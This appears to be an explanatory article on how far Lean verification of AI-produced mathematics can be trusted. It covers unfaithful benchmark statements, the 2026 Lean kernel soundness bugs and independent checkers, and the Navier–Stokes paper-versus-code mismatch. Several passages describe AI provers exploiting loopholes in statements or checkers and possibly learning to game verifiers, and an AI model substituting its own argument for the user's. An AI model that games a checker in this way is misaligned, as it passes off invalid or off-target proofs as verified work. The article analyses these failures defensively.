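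Contradictory hypotheses can be harder to spot than a prime number equal to 4. In an early version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, so a hypothesis ruled out any smaller period. But the definition allowed 0 as a period, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. No sequence could satisfy the hypothesis, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

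A definition can also differ from what its name suggests. Formal Conjectures once had this definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)             -- wrong: no polynomial qualifies
  -- corrected line:  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Here `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ. Lean defines it for every i, and its value is 0, an even number, whenever i is greater than the degree of the polynomial. So 1 + x, for example, fails the test because its coefficient of x² is 0.

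A formal statement can be wrong even when it uses a definition from Mathlib. The Lean version of Problem 274, about covering a group with pieces that do not overlap, used Mathlib's definition of a partition. For subgroups, that definition requires the pieces to generate the whole group, but not to cover it. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

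Lean's default values cause a large share of these errors. Lean sets division by 0 to 0, the real square root of −1 to 0, and 2 − 3 to 0 in the natural numbers. Problem 480 asks whether, for any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy |x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n). The formal statement should have required that n is not 0, but its author typed m instead. When n = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so every nonzero m gives a solution. Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on this error, as the mathematician John Baez noted when he corrected his own post about the AI companies' claims.

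The same Lean conventions can be harmless when another condition rules out the cases where they would cause trouble. Problem 728 contains the subtraction a + b − n, which Lean would evaluate as 0 if n were larger than a + b, but the lower bound on a + b rules this out.

Errors in a benchmark can make AI provers look worse or better than they are. Two provers had failed to prove any of 20 statements with certified flaws. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. When the researchers repaired statements that were weaker than intended, measured success rates fell.

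### How often it happens

Careful experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020. The team, most of them in Buzzard's department at Imperial College London, spent ten months on the work and reviewed every statement in depth. They then ran three AI audits on each file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and checked the findings themselves. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, or 22%. For another seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. Nobody has reported a further error since the release, but the 22% includes only errors that the audits could find.

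Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements from a fixed test set in Formal Conjectures, using earlier corrections, manual checks and AI-assisted checks. They found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning from the source but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the source. Only half of the sample were research results, and the rest were textbook facts and simple tests, so the rate for research statements may well be higher.

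Counting corrections is a poor substitute for such an audit. Firsching and colleagues report 291 corrections in a collection of 7,559 statements, while Browning and colleagues report 511 in the same collection, which they put at 3,604 statements. The two groups evidently count both corrections and statements differently, and neither ratio includes undiscovered errors.

Software can check far more statements but detects fewer kinds of error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,318 statements, many of them duplicates, from 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they certified a flaw. Half of those flaws concern the use of axioms or `sorry` in one benchmark rather than the meaning of a statement. In FormalMath, the largest of the five with 5,560 problems, the checks certified 141 flaws, about 2.5%. This is a minimum,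 since the software could not check whether a formal statement matched the problem in ordinary language.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author, an expert, compared seven formal statements that an AI system had translated from research papers with the originals and found four faithful. All four came from withdrawn papers that the researchers had used to choose the AI model. The three from other papers all failed: one had a `sorry` in its central definition, one covered only half of an equivalence, and one made its probabilities trivial. A sample of seven, selected in this way, cannot give a general rate of faithful translation.

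A Google DeepMind project on the Erdős problems gives some idea of how often an AI system answers the wrong question. People graded 200 of its ordinary-language solutions and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) meaningfully correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the 6.5% figure and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, but it would close only part of it. Lean would reject the flawed arguments, but it could accept correct proofs of the wrong question, and 50 of the graded solutions were technically correct but not meaningfully so.

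### Ways to check a statement

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | All kinds, including errors in the source | Edge cases that the reader overlooks | Reading the source, the statement and its definitions |
| Audit by an AI model | Missing conditions, wrong definitions | Faults that need deep knowledge of the field | Sorting real errors from false alarms |
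| Test lemmas | Definitions that fail on simple cases | Misreadings of the source | Choosing a few good tests |
| Equivalence to a second version | A slip in one of the versions | A misunderstanding that both share | Writing or reading the second version |
| Back-translation | Dropped conditions, wrong quantifiers | Default values, errors in the source | Comparing two texts in ordinary language |
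| Attempts to prove and disprove | False, contradictory or trivial statements | Weakened statements that are still hard | Inspecting each surprising result |

Expert review takes the most time, but some errors can't be caught without it. Formal Conjectures requires a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. When Browning and colleagues could not tell what a theorem was supposed to mean, they wrote to its authors, and they thank twelve mathematicians for answers that neither a test lemma nor a second model could have supplied.

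AI audits are cheap to run, but people have to weed out the false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real one. Browning and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for the audits of the *Annals* statements, which used newer models, but those audits found mistakes that careful reviewers had missed.

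Test lemmas are simple facts that should be true if a definition is right. Trying to prove that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have revealed the faulty definition at once. Such tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the statements in Formal Conjectures. Lean can prove many of them by direct computation, so people mainly have to think of cases where the definition might fail.

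Proving that two formulations are equivalent is a stricter test. In topology, a perfect set is a closed set in which every point is a limit of other points of the set. The first version of the ProofNet benchmark contained this definition in full, and a later version used Mathlib's. A proof that the two agree would guard against a mistake in either one. An AI system could write the proof, but a person must still understand at least one of the formulations. The test is less useful for whole theorems, because any two statements that both have proofs are logically equivalent. Problem 728 has a proof both with and without the upper bound, so a prover could establish the equivalence by proving each version separately, without revealing that the two versions are different problems.

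In back-translation, a model that has not seen the original problem turns the Lean code into ordinary language, and a person compares the result with the source. Someone who doesn't know Lean can do this in minutes for a short problem. But the model may describe what the code seems intended to mean instead of what it actually means. For example, it may translate Lean's division as plain division without mentioning what happens at 0. In the reviews in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one AI reviewer compared the Lean code directly with the source, clause by clause, for each of 200 statements, while another looked for an easy proof or refutation that used a loophole.

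Provers are good at finding such loopholes. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues say that the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly reveal wrong statements. Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) report in *Aristotle* that the prover Aristotle also found four false exercises in a Lean textbook by Tao, with a counterexample to each. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement. But if the statement is only slightly too weak, the proof may still be long and difficult and give no cause for suspicion.

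### Whether reading the statement is the easy part

Statements in number theory are usually easy to read, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. Problem 728 needs only whole numbers, factorials and a logarithm, and a patient student could check every symbol in its Lean version. The student would still have to be alert, since one wrong letter made the formal statement of Problem 480 differ from the intended one.

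The Lean version of a conjecture that Robin Hartshorne made in 1974 is no longer:

```lean
theorem hartshorne_conjecture (n : ℕ) (hn : 7 ≤ n)
    (F : VectorBundles (ProjectiveSpace (Fin (n + 1)) (Spec (.of ℂ))))
    (hF : F.rank = 2) : Nonempty (F.Splitting (Fin 2)) := by
  sorry
```

In words, every vector bundle of rank 2 on a projective space of dimension 7 or more splits into two simpler bundles. To understand the `n + 1` in the second line, a reader has to know that projective space of dimension n has n + 1 coordinates. To check that the theorem matches what Hartshorne meant, the reader must also look up `VectorBundles`, `ProjectiveSpace`, `Spec`, `rank` and `Splitting`, and the definitions they depend on. If `Splitting` were defined so loosely that every bundle had one, the conjecture would be trivial, and the reader couldn't tell from these lines.

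Much research mathematics is even harder to state formally. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 *Annals* papers from 1 to 5 for how hard they would be to state in Lean. Only 40 received a 1, meaning that Mathlib already had every definition. Another 30 received a 5, because formalising their definitions would be a major research project. The team formalised 36 level-1 statements, 11 level-2 statements and three level-3 statements, but none of the 74 at levels 4 and 5. Coverage was best in combinatorics (eight of 13 papers) and worst in the study of Lie groups (none of 16).

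These ratings have little to do with how hard the theorems are to prove. Some of the theorems that are easiest to state, in finite group theory, have proofs that depend on the classification of finite simple groups, which itself takes more than ten thousand pages to prove. Other theorems are hard to state precisely because experts don't write down their conventions. A paper may refer to a solution of a differential equation without specifying which of several standard definitions applies, and a translator who picks the wrong one will produce a different theorem.

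The team released the 50 statements as a challenge on 17 August 2026. By 2 October, less than seven weeks later, people using AI systems had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of them. The statements had taken a team of mathematicians ten months. The submitters could consult the published proofs, and nobody controlled how much they helped their systems or how much computing power they used.

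## The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 and the use of independent checkers

Even a faithful formal statement is no protection if the kernel accepts false proofs, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one. Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the proof checker Candle, published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have wondered for almost a century whether the conjecture is true.

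### From the disproof to the fix

Much of de Moura's postmortem appears in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance and which contained no `sorry`, on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof, and reported the fault as issue #14576. Since anything follows from `False`, an author could have used the fault to prove any statement. Lean's developers had a first repair ready within about an hour. Joachim Breitner proposed some improvements to it, and the corrected version, 4.32.2, came out the same day.

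The fault lay in how the kernel handled some inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its objects. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another type within its own definition, as in this harmless example:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree   -- a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees
```

`List` takes a parameter, the type of the list's entries, which here is `Tree`. Before the kernel works with a nested type, it translates it into an auxiliary type without the nesting. This translation dropped phantom parameters, which appear in a type's heading but are not used in its contents, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a contradiction.

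Nobody was likely to trigger the fault by accident. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code before the kernel sees it, checks these expressions and would have caught the error. To bypass it, an author needs a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean compiles a file and can send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura called the fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, a security advisory, rates the fault's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10.

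*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kumar used the disproof as part of his company's launch and that everyone who reviewed the code, including Claude, could see the cheat. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts such scrutiny, but the same trick would be harder to notice in a file of several million lines. Even so, Buzzard's search of the Fermat code for lines that were neither definitions nor proofs would probably have found this kind of metaprogram.

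### What the other checkers did

Kumar's disproof had also passed Chris Bailey's nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated fault. It did not check that projections, the expressions that extract one field from a structure, named the right type. The disproof exploited this fault with an expression placed where Lean's kernel did not check it.

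Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda, and a corrected version had been available for a week, when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that AI models had become strong enough to find bugs of this kind, which would explain why people found two so close together.

Lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, was missing the same check as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, so it would probably have accepted the disproof too. An up-to-date copy of nanoda was the better safeguard, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 urge people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update both programs.

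Mathlib appears to be unaffected. Exploiting the fault there would have required getting a suspicious metaprogram past Mathlib's reviewers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, from a public site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, also shows that nanoda, lean4lean and the current official kernel, which includes the repair, all accept the library. The repaired kernel should have rejected any proof in that copy of Mathlib that relied on the missing check.

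### More faults in the following weeks

Bug #14576 was one of several faults found that summer, mostly with the help of AI. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) play down the danger because the attack needed a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

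Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Lean's notes on it (2026) list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust and describe five as fixes for soundness faults, which can let the kernel accept a false theorem. The five faults include the two July bugs. According to the notes, two of the five faults affected people who used Comparator.

Eleven days later the developers released version 4.33.1, which fixed further faults (Lean release notes, 2026). Daniel Selsam, of OpenAI, had used the company's internal models to find a flaw in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The answer to one comparison could depend on which comparisons came before it, and an OpenAI agent used this to produce two different proofs of `False`. The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition also had a fault that led to a false proof. A third problem was in Lean's runtime,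 the code that manages memory for the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow a counter, corrupt the memory and possibly obtain a proof of `False`.

In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that an attacker does not need to exploit a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in Lean's function for extracting part of a string and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

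*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about Kumar's disproof, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. But Lean's kernel has more to do than the kernels of HOL Light and Isabelle. In those two systems, code outside the kernel builds inductive types from simpler principles, so a mistake in that code normally makes a definition fail. Lean's kernel processes inductive types itself, and several of the faults found in July and August were in that part.

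Each discovery also makes earlier verdicts less certain. Anthropic's agents finished their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 17 August, four days before the release of version 4.33.1, so anyone who checked it in those first days used a kernel with the faults that Selsam and others had found. This gives little reason to doubt the proof, because people had to construct the known exploits deliberately. Rechecking the proof with a current kernel would take computer time but would settle the matter. Anyone who reports a verdict should therefore name the exact version of each checker, and someone should repeat the check after a serious fix.

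### What each safeguard catches

After the July bug, the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it would invest in more testing and more independent checkers. People already had several ways to check a suspicious proof, each of which can miss different kinds of error.

The quickest check is an axiom audit with `#print axioms`, but it does not check notation. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The theorem is true under the new definition because 1 × 0 is 0, so the kernel correctly accepts it. The axiom list shows no problem, and even Lean's commands for displaying a theorem print it as 1 + 0 = 0.

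Comparator would stop Rute's trick, because the trusted statement, kept in a separate file, uses ordinary addition. Lean Eval, Lean's public benchmark, relies on Comparator and counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Each problem is written once, and software sets up a separate Comparator workspace for it.

Exporting a proof to a file blocks attacks that need a metaprogram running beside the kernel, like the one Hulin found, because a checker can read the file without running any of the author's code. Exporting did not stop Kumar's attack, because the harmful expression was part of the definition itself and remained in the exported data. The July bug therefore also affected people who used Comparator.

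An independent checker reads the same export with different code. Because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, the memory fault did not affect it. Independent checkers can also avoid faults in GMP, the library that the official kernel uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Old versions of GMP have bugs that can give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's developers stopped using them in August. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, says the job takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a capable amateur. The guide also explains that a checker needs a parser to read the export and a printer to show people what it contains. A mistake in the printer could make a reader think the checker had accepted a different theorem.

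| Safeguard | Faults it catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit | `sorry` and added axioms | Altered notation, wrong statements, kernel faults |
| Comparator | A theorem that differs from the trusted statement | Errors in the trusted statement, kernel faults that survive export |
| Proof export | Attacks by code running beside the kernel | Invalid proofs that a checker fails to reject |
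| Independent checker | Faults in the official kernel, runtime or arithmetic library | Faults that both checkers share, proofs that exploit a different fault in each, wrong statements |
| Kernel Arena | Checkers that fail on known kinds of invalid proof | Faults that nobody has turned into a test |

### Whether a second checker multiplies the odds

The usual argument for a second checker is about probability. Suppose two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the fault in an invalid proof. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1 in a million. If a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that the other shares, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, because the second checker misses about a tenth of the faults that escape the first. If half of the misses have a shared cause, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, so the second checker only halves the risk.

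The faults of July and August 2026 give some evidence about how often checkers fail together:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types | Affected | Not affected, but an older version had another fault that the same proof exploited | Affected |
| Test for propositions | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Stored comparisons | Affected | Not affected | Rejected a test based on it |
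| Memory corruption | Affected | Not affected | Possibly affected, since it uses Lean's runtime |

The fault in the test for propositions is the clearest case of a shared bug, because one false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, which different people wrote in different languages. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. For the fault in stored comparisons, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that nanoda and lean4lean rejected the invalid proof. Older versions of the official kernel accepted it, as did two less established checkers, rpylean and nyaya.

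Four faults are too few for an estimate, and they are not a random sample, because people found them by searching for weaknesses. But in two of the four, at least one independent checker had the same fault as the official kernel, which is hard to reconcile with odds of 1 in a million.

The probability argument also assumes that invalid proofs arise by chance. Kumar's disproof exploited a different fault in each checker, so it did not need a shared bug. Anyone who knows of one weakness in each checker can try to combine them, even if the weaknesses are independent. AI provers may come to exploit flaws in checkers without anyone intending it, because their training rewards proofs that a checker accepts. If an invalid proof exists that gets past every checker in use, a prover that tries millions of variations may find it.

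A second checker is still worth running, because Kumar's disproof needed two faults to succeed and a fix for one was already available. A third checker that shared little code with the others would have made his task even harder.

### Testing the checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that compares checkers. In late November 2026 its test suite contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. A checker may decline a test, for example because it does not support a feature of Lean, and this does not count as an error.

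Lean Kernel Arena listed five checkers in February and 36 by late November, though some of the 36 were variants of the same program. They were written in languages that include COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. Fifteen, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another 12 accepted none of them but declined to give a verdict on at least one, and the other nine accepted at least one.

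The checkers can also reject valid proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. A false rejection wastes people's time, but it doesn't lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

Running a second checker takes little processor time. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda took 16 minutes, and nano-lean, the fastest checker tested, took about one minute. Anyone who can store the exported Mathlib file can run several checkers on it within a few hours.

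A perfect score is still weak evidence about faults outside the suite. The 97 tests are not a random sample of invalid proofs, since many of them reproduce faults that developers have already fixed. Even if they were, a checker that rejected them all could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to reject about 3,000 in a row to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site's setup reports any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so some of its 97 correct answers could be crashes.

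The checkers often failed on the same tests. Nine accepted invalid proofs, making 29 such errors in total. If the errors had been independent, they would have fallen on about 25 different tests, but they fell on 14. Six of the checkers accepted the same invalid proof. In two pairs among the six, the checkers appear from their names to be variants of one program, but that still leaves four separate projects with the same mistake. Some tests are harder than others, and in real use some invalid proofs would be harder to catch too.

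Copied code is one reason checkers share errors. For instance, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a version of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. This version started from nanoda's code, so it may have inherited faults. Authors who share no code can still make the same mistake, because they learn from the same official kernel and guides. If the official kernel handles a rare case incorrectly, a checker that faithfully copies its behaviour will too.

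AI systems now write checkers as well as proofs. An AI agent using the coding tool Claude Code wrote all of vow-lean-kernel in a new programming language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. It also declined 11 invalid proofs and 33 valid ones. AI may make it easy to produce many checkers, but checkers written by one model could all misread Lean's rules in the same way, and someone would have to check for this.

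### Checkers with proofs of their own

A verified checker comes with a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, it cannot accept a false theorem, which testing cannot guarantee. For Lean, the proof must show that the program accepts only what Lean's written rules allow and that those rules never lead to a false theorem. The second part is shown by interpreting every Lean type as a set and every proof as evidence that a statement about sets is true.

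Carneiro intended lean4lean to become a verified checker. *Lean4Lean (2024)* explains that he wrote it in Lean because people can write a program and prove things about it in the same language. Lean4lean can check all of Lean's own library and Mathlib. He proved some parts of the checker correct, and the work uncovered a soundness bug. But the proofs protect only against faults in the parts they cover, and they evidently did not cover the code for inductive types, where lean4lean had the July bug.

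The other half was also incomplete. Researchers know how to interpret Lean's rules in set theory, but the abstract of a January 2026 conference talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean (2026)*, says that nobody had formalised the proof that this interpretation is sound. It adds that the theory of Lean's rules is not yet completely understood. The argument that the rules are safe therefore still depended on proofs checked by human readers.

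Two newer programs in the Arena, con-leche in Lean and con-ron in Rust, gave no wrong answers in November. Each rejected 94 invalid proofs, accepted 144 valid ones and declined the rest, and both accepted Mathlib. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that another Rust program also gave no wrong answers, with 95 rejections and 147 acceptances. These are good results, but they cannot establish that a checker is sound relative to set theory. Soundness in this sense means that, as long as the set theory is consistent, no file can get a false theorem past the checker, even one that an attacker has built for the purpose. Only a proof about the checker can establish this.

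Even a complete proof of soundness would leave people with assumptions to check:

- The soundness theorem is itself a formal statement. Someone has to read it and confirm that its definitions describe Lean's real rules and the real export format.
- If Lean's own kernel checked the soundness proof, a fault in that kernel could have let a false proof through. People can reduce this circularity by running other checkers on the soundness proof.
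- The proof concerns the checker's source code or an idealised version of it, while the computer runs compiled code. A fault in the runtime, like the August memory bug, could affect a checker whose logic is perfect.
- The set theory that the proof relies on must be consistent.

The first of these is the same kind of work as checking the statement of any other theorem, but people need to do it only once for each checker, not for every proof. A verified checker could therefore save much auditing if the definition of Lean's rules were short and stable. But Lean changes often, and each change to the kernel's rules would require a matching change to the definition and the proof.

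Kumar's Candle shows that it is possible to verify a whole checker, but it uses the simpler logic of HOL Light, so it cannot check Lean proofs directly.

### What set theory has to assume

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, but Lean's rules are somewhat stronger. Lean sorts its types into an endless series of levels called universes, each containing the ones below it, so that no type has to contain itself. To interpret a universe as a set, mathematicians use an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets, such as taking all the subsets of a set, never reach it. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a size exists.

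Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, credit Benjamin Werner and Carneiro with showing that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so if either system contains a contradiction, the other does too. Broekhoff (2025), in slides from Radboud University, quotes a different version from Carneiro, who assumes n inaccessible cardinals for every whole number n. The difference does not matter for any single Lean proof, which uses only finitely many universes.

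Nobody can remove the assumption altogether. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A soundness proof written in Lean must therefore either assume something beyond Lean's usual axioms or cover only part of Lean, such as proofs that use a limited number of universes.

Bresolin and Mamino also prove a more precise result about statements that concern only whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such a statement is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture are both such statements. If Kumar's disproof had followed Lean's rules, mathematicians could have turned it into a disproof in that set theory. Because it broke those rules, the faulty kernel's acceptance of it was not evidence about the Collatz conjecture.

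## The Navier–Stokes proof whose formal code differs from the paper

A successful check of Lean code covers the accompanying mathematical paper only if both contain the same argument. In October 2026, three researchers compared a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean code, both of which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and found places where the arguments differ.

### What OpenAI released

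The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000.

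On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and the code, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

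Allowing an outside force makes the problem easier because one can choose almost any flow first and then define the force f as whatever makes the equation balance. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and gets longer and thinner. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous near its centre, but they cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

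The description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* code calls it "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the Navier–Stokes paper and a companion paper on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. "Results" could mean only the main theorems or every numbered lemma, and much of the later dispute depends on which it means.

### What the formal theorem says

The official Clay problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. Statements A and B say that without an outside force, a flow that starts smoothly stays smooth forever. Statements C and D say that for some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth flow lasts forever. A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a space that repeats in every direction.

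OpenAI's Lean theorems are statements C and D of the official problem, which allow an external force, for every positive viscosity. They settle the official problem, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the unforced versions by "the Navier–Stokes problem". On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims to prove blow-up without any force, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as a stronger solution than OpenAI's. That proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

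The main theorem in OpenAI's paper gives more detail than statement C. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the theorem states that the fluid starts at rest, that the force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and that the fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The formal version of C, as OpenAI describes it, states only that no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts forever. The code may well prove the other details as intermediate steps, but anyone who wants to rely on them has to find and read the relevant theorems.

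Anyone can repeat the machine check, because OpenAI published instructions for running Comparator on the code. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Two weeks after the release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but were struggling to read it. People were much slower to check the written proof. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* notes that no refereed independent verification had appeared by 12 September, and in October Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that independent researchers were still checking the solution.

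### A wrong argument that becomes a correct Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a school-level example to show why checking the formal code may not verify the paper's argument. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof, which wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean.

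The theorem is true, but the factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, while the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is a square times a number that can't be negative. A Lean proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
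  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` checks algebraic identities, so it would fail if the third line contained the wrong factorisation. A model that has to produce working code must therefore abandon the user's argument. GPT-6 Astra did this and returned a proof with the correct factors. If the user had checked only that Lean accepted the file, they would still believe the wrong factorisation.

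The model can also replace a correct argument. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is never negative for a symmetric matrix A. Their proof first changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. The model skipped this step and used the fact that tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. This proof is shorter and arguably better, but it does not check the user's proof.

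Both results follow from how people usually set up autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into formal code. They give the system a formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the statement. No step compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

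### One extra derivative in Lemma 8.6

Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, one of which is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about a smooth function F on a plane, not about fluids. F repeats in two directions, like wallpaper, and its average is 0. The lemma treats F as the rate at which an unknown pattern changes along a certain slanted direction, and reconstructs the pattern from F. Later steps that use this pattern require a bound on its size and on the size of its derivatives.

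According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound the pattern's derivatives up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs bounds up to order m + 5. Other theorems in the code have the same extra derivative.

The reason is that the two proofs add up an infinite sum differently. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k₁ and k₂ that are not both 0. Reconstructing the pattern means dividing each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never 0, but when it is small, the division makes the wave larger. At worst, the wave grows by a factor proportional to its frequency, which is roughly the size of k₁ and k₂. Each derivative of F that one can bound offsets one such factor. With m + 4 derivatives, the terms of the sum shrink like the frequency to the power −3, which is fast enough for a sum over pairs of whole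 numbers to be finite. The Lean code uses m + 5 derivatives and gets terms that shrink like the power −4.

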